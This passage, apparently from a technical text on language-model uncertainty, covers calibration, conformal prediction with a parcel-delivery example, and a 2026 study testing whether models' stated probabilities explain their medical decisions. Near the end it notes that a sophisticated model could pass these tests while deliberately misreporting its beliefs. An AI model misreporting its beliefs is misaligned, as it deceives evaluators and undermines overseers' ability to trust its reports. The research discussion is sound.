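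A proof about a language model cannot by itself show that the model's answers are true. If the model receives the same prompt whether Ana's boots are in the warehouse or in her flat, it answers "arrived" with the same probability p in both situations. It is right with probability p if the boots have arrived and at most 1 − p if they haven't, so it can't be right more than half the time in both situations. Better evidence might distinguish these two situations, but that evidence would be wrong in others.

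To say how often the model is right, the shop needs to know how often each situation occurs, and for that it needs cases in which somebody has checked the facts. Koomullil conjectures, without proof, that a system also needs labelled data from outside to prove that its confidence scores are *calibrated*. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are correct.

*Conformal prediction* turns labelled data into a guarantee. It is related to the method for setting a gate's threshold in the previous section, but it produces a set of answers that probably contains the correct one. For a 90% guarantee with 99 labelled questions, it works as follows:

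1. For each question, calculate a score for how implausible the model finds the correct answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold.
3. For a new question, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 90%, by the same ranking argument used for the gate's threshold. This guarantee holds however the language model works, but a poor model produces larger, less useful sets.

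The guarantee is an average over questions, so a particular answer may be much less reliable. Suppose the shop asks about 100 parcels. For 50 of them, the method returns both "arrived" and "not arrived", so the truth is always included. For the other 50, it returns a single answer, and 10 of those answers are wrong. The sets contain the truth in 90% of cases, which is the guaranteed rate, but if the shop acts only on the single answers, it will be wrong 20% of the time. The guarantee also no longer holds when new questions differ from the labelled ones.

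### Do stated beliefs guide decisions?

An accurate probability is of little use to the shop if the assistant's decisions have nothing to do with it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a way to test whether the beliefs that a language model reports could explain what it does. They showed models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation with the same description, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then applied two tests:

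- **Sufficiency.** Once the stated probability is known, the model's decision should provide no further information about whether the patient is really ill. If a model gives two groups of patients a probability of 30%, but diagnoses the condition more often in the group where more people have it, it is using information that the 30% leaves out.
- **Guidance.** As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill.

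The tests do not require the researchers to know how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. They allow any consistent set of preferences and some randomness in the choices. Both tests are necessary, because a model that reported random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the first.

Yamin and colleagues tested four model configurations from 2025 on four medical tasks with 200 cases each. All 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly, they predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together.

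| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% |

For the three stronger configurations, the stated probability therefore contained most of the relevant information in the decision, but this varied between tasks. With DeepSeek-R1 on the heart-disease task, adding the decision reduced the error by 22.4%. Results were better on the guidance test, where choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations. Only Llama-4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated the condition, and the other six were consistent with choices that stayed the same over part of the range.

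Reported beliefs can guide decisions and still be incoherent. The researchers also asked the models for the probability of illness given each possible value of a further fact about the patient, and for the probability of each value. The average of the first set of probabilities, weighted by the second, should equal the original probability of illness. The models' averages were generally much further off than those of a simple statistical model, even for models that had done well on the other tests.

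Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both main tests exactly when it behaves, on the tested cases, like some nearly rational decision-maker who really holds the stated beliefs. They note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting. Because the tests do not examine the model's internals, a model could also pass if its stated probabilities did not influence its decisions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, internal judgments similarly accompanied choices but barely influenced them. Passing does not require accuracy either, since a model that overestimated every patient's risk by half could pass both tests if it consistently acted on the inflated figures.
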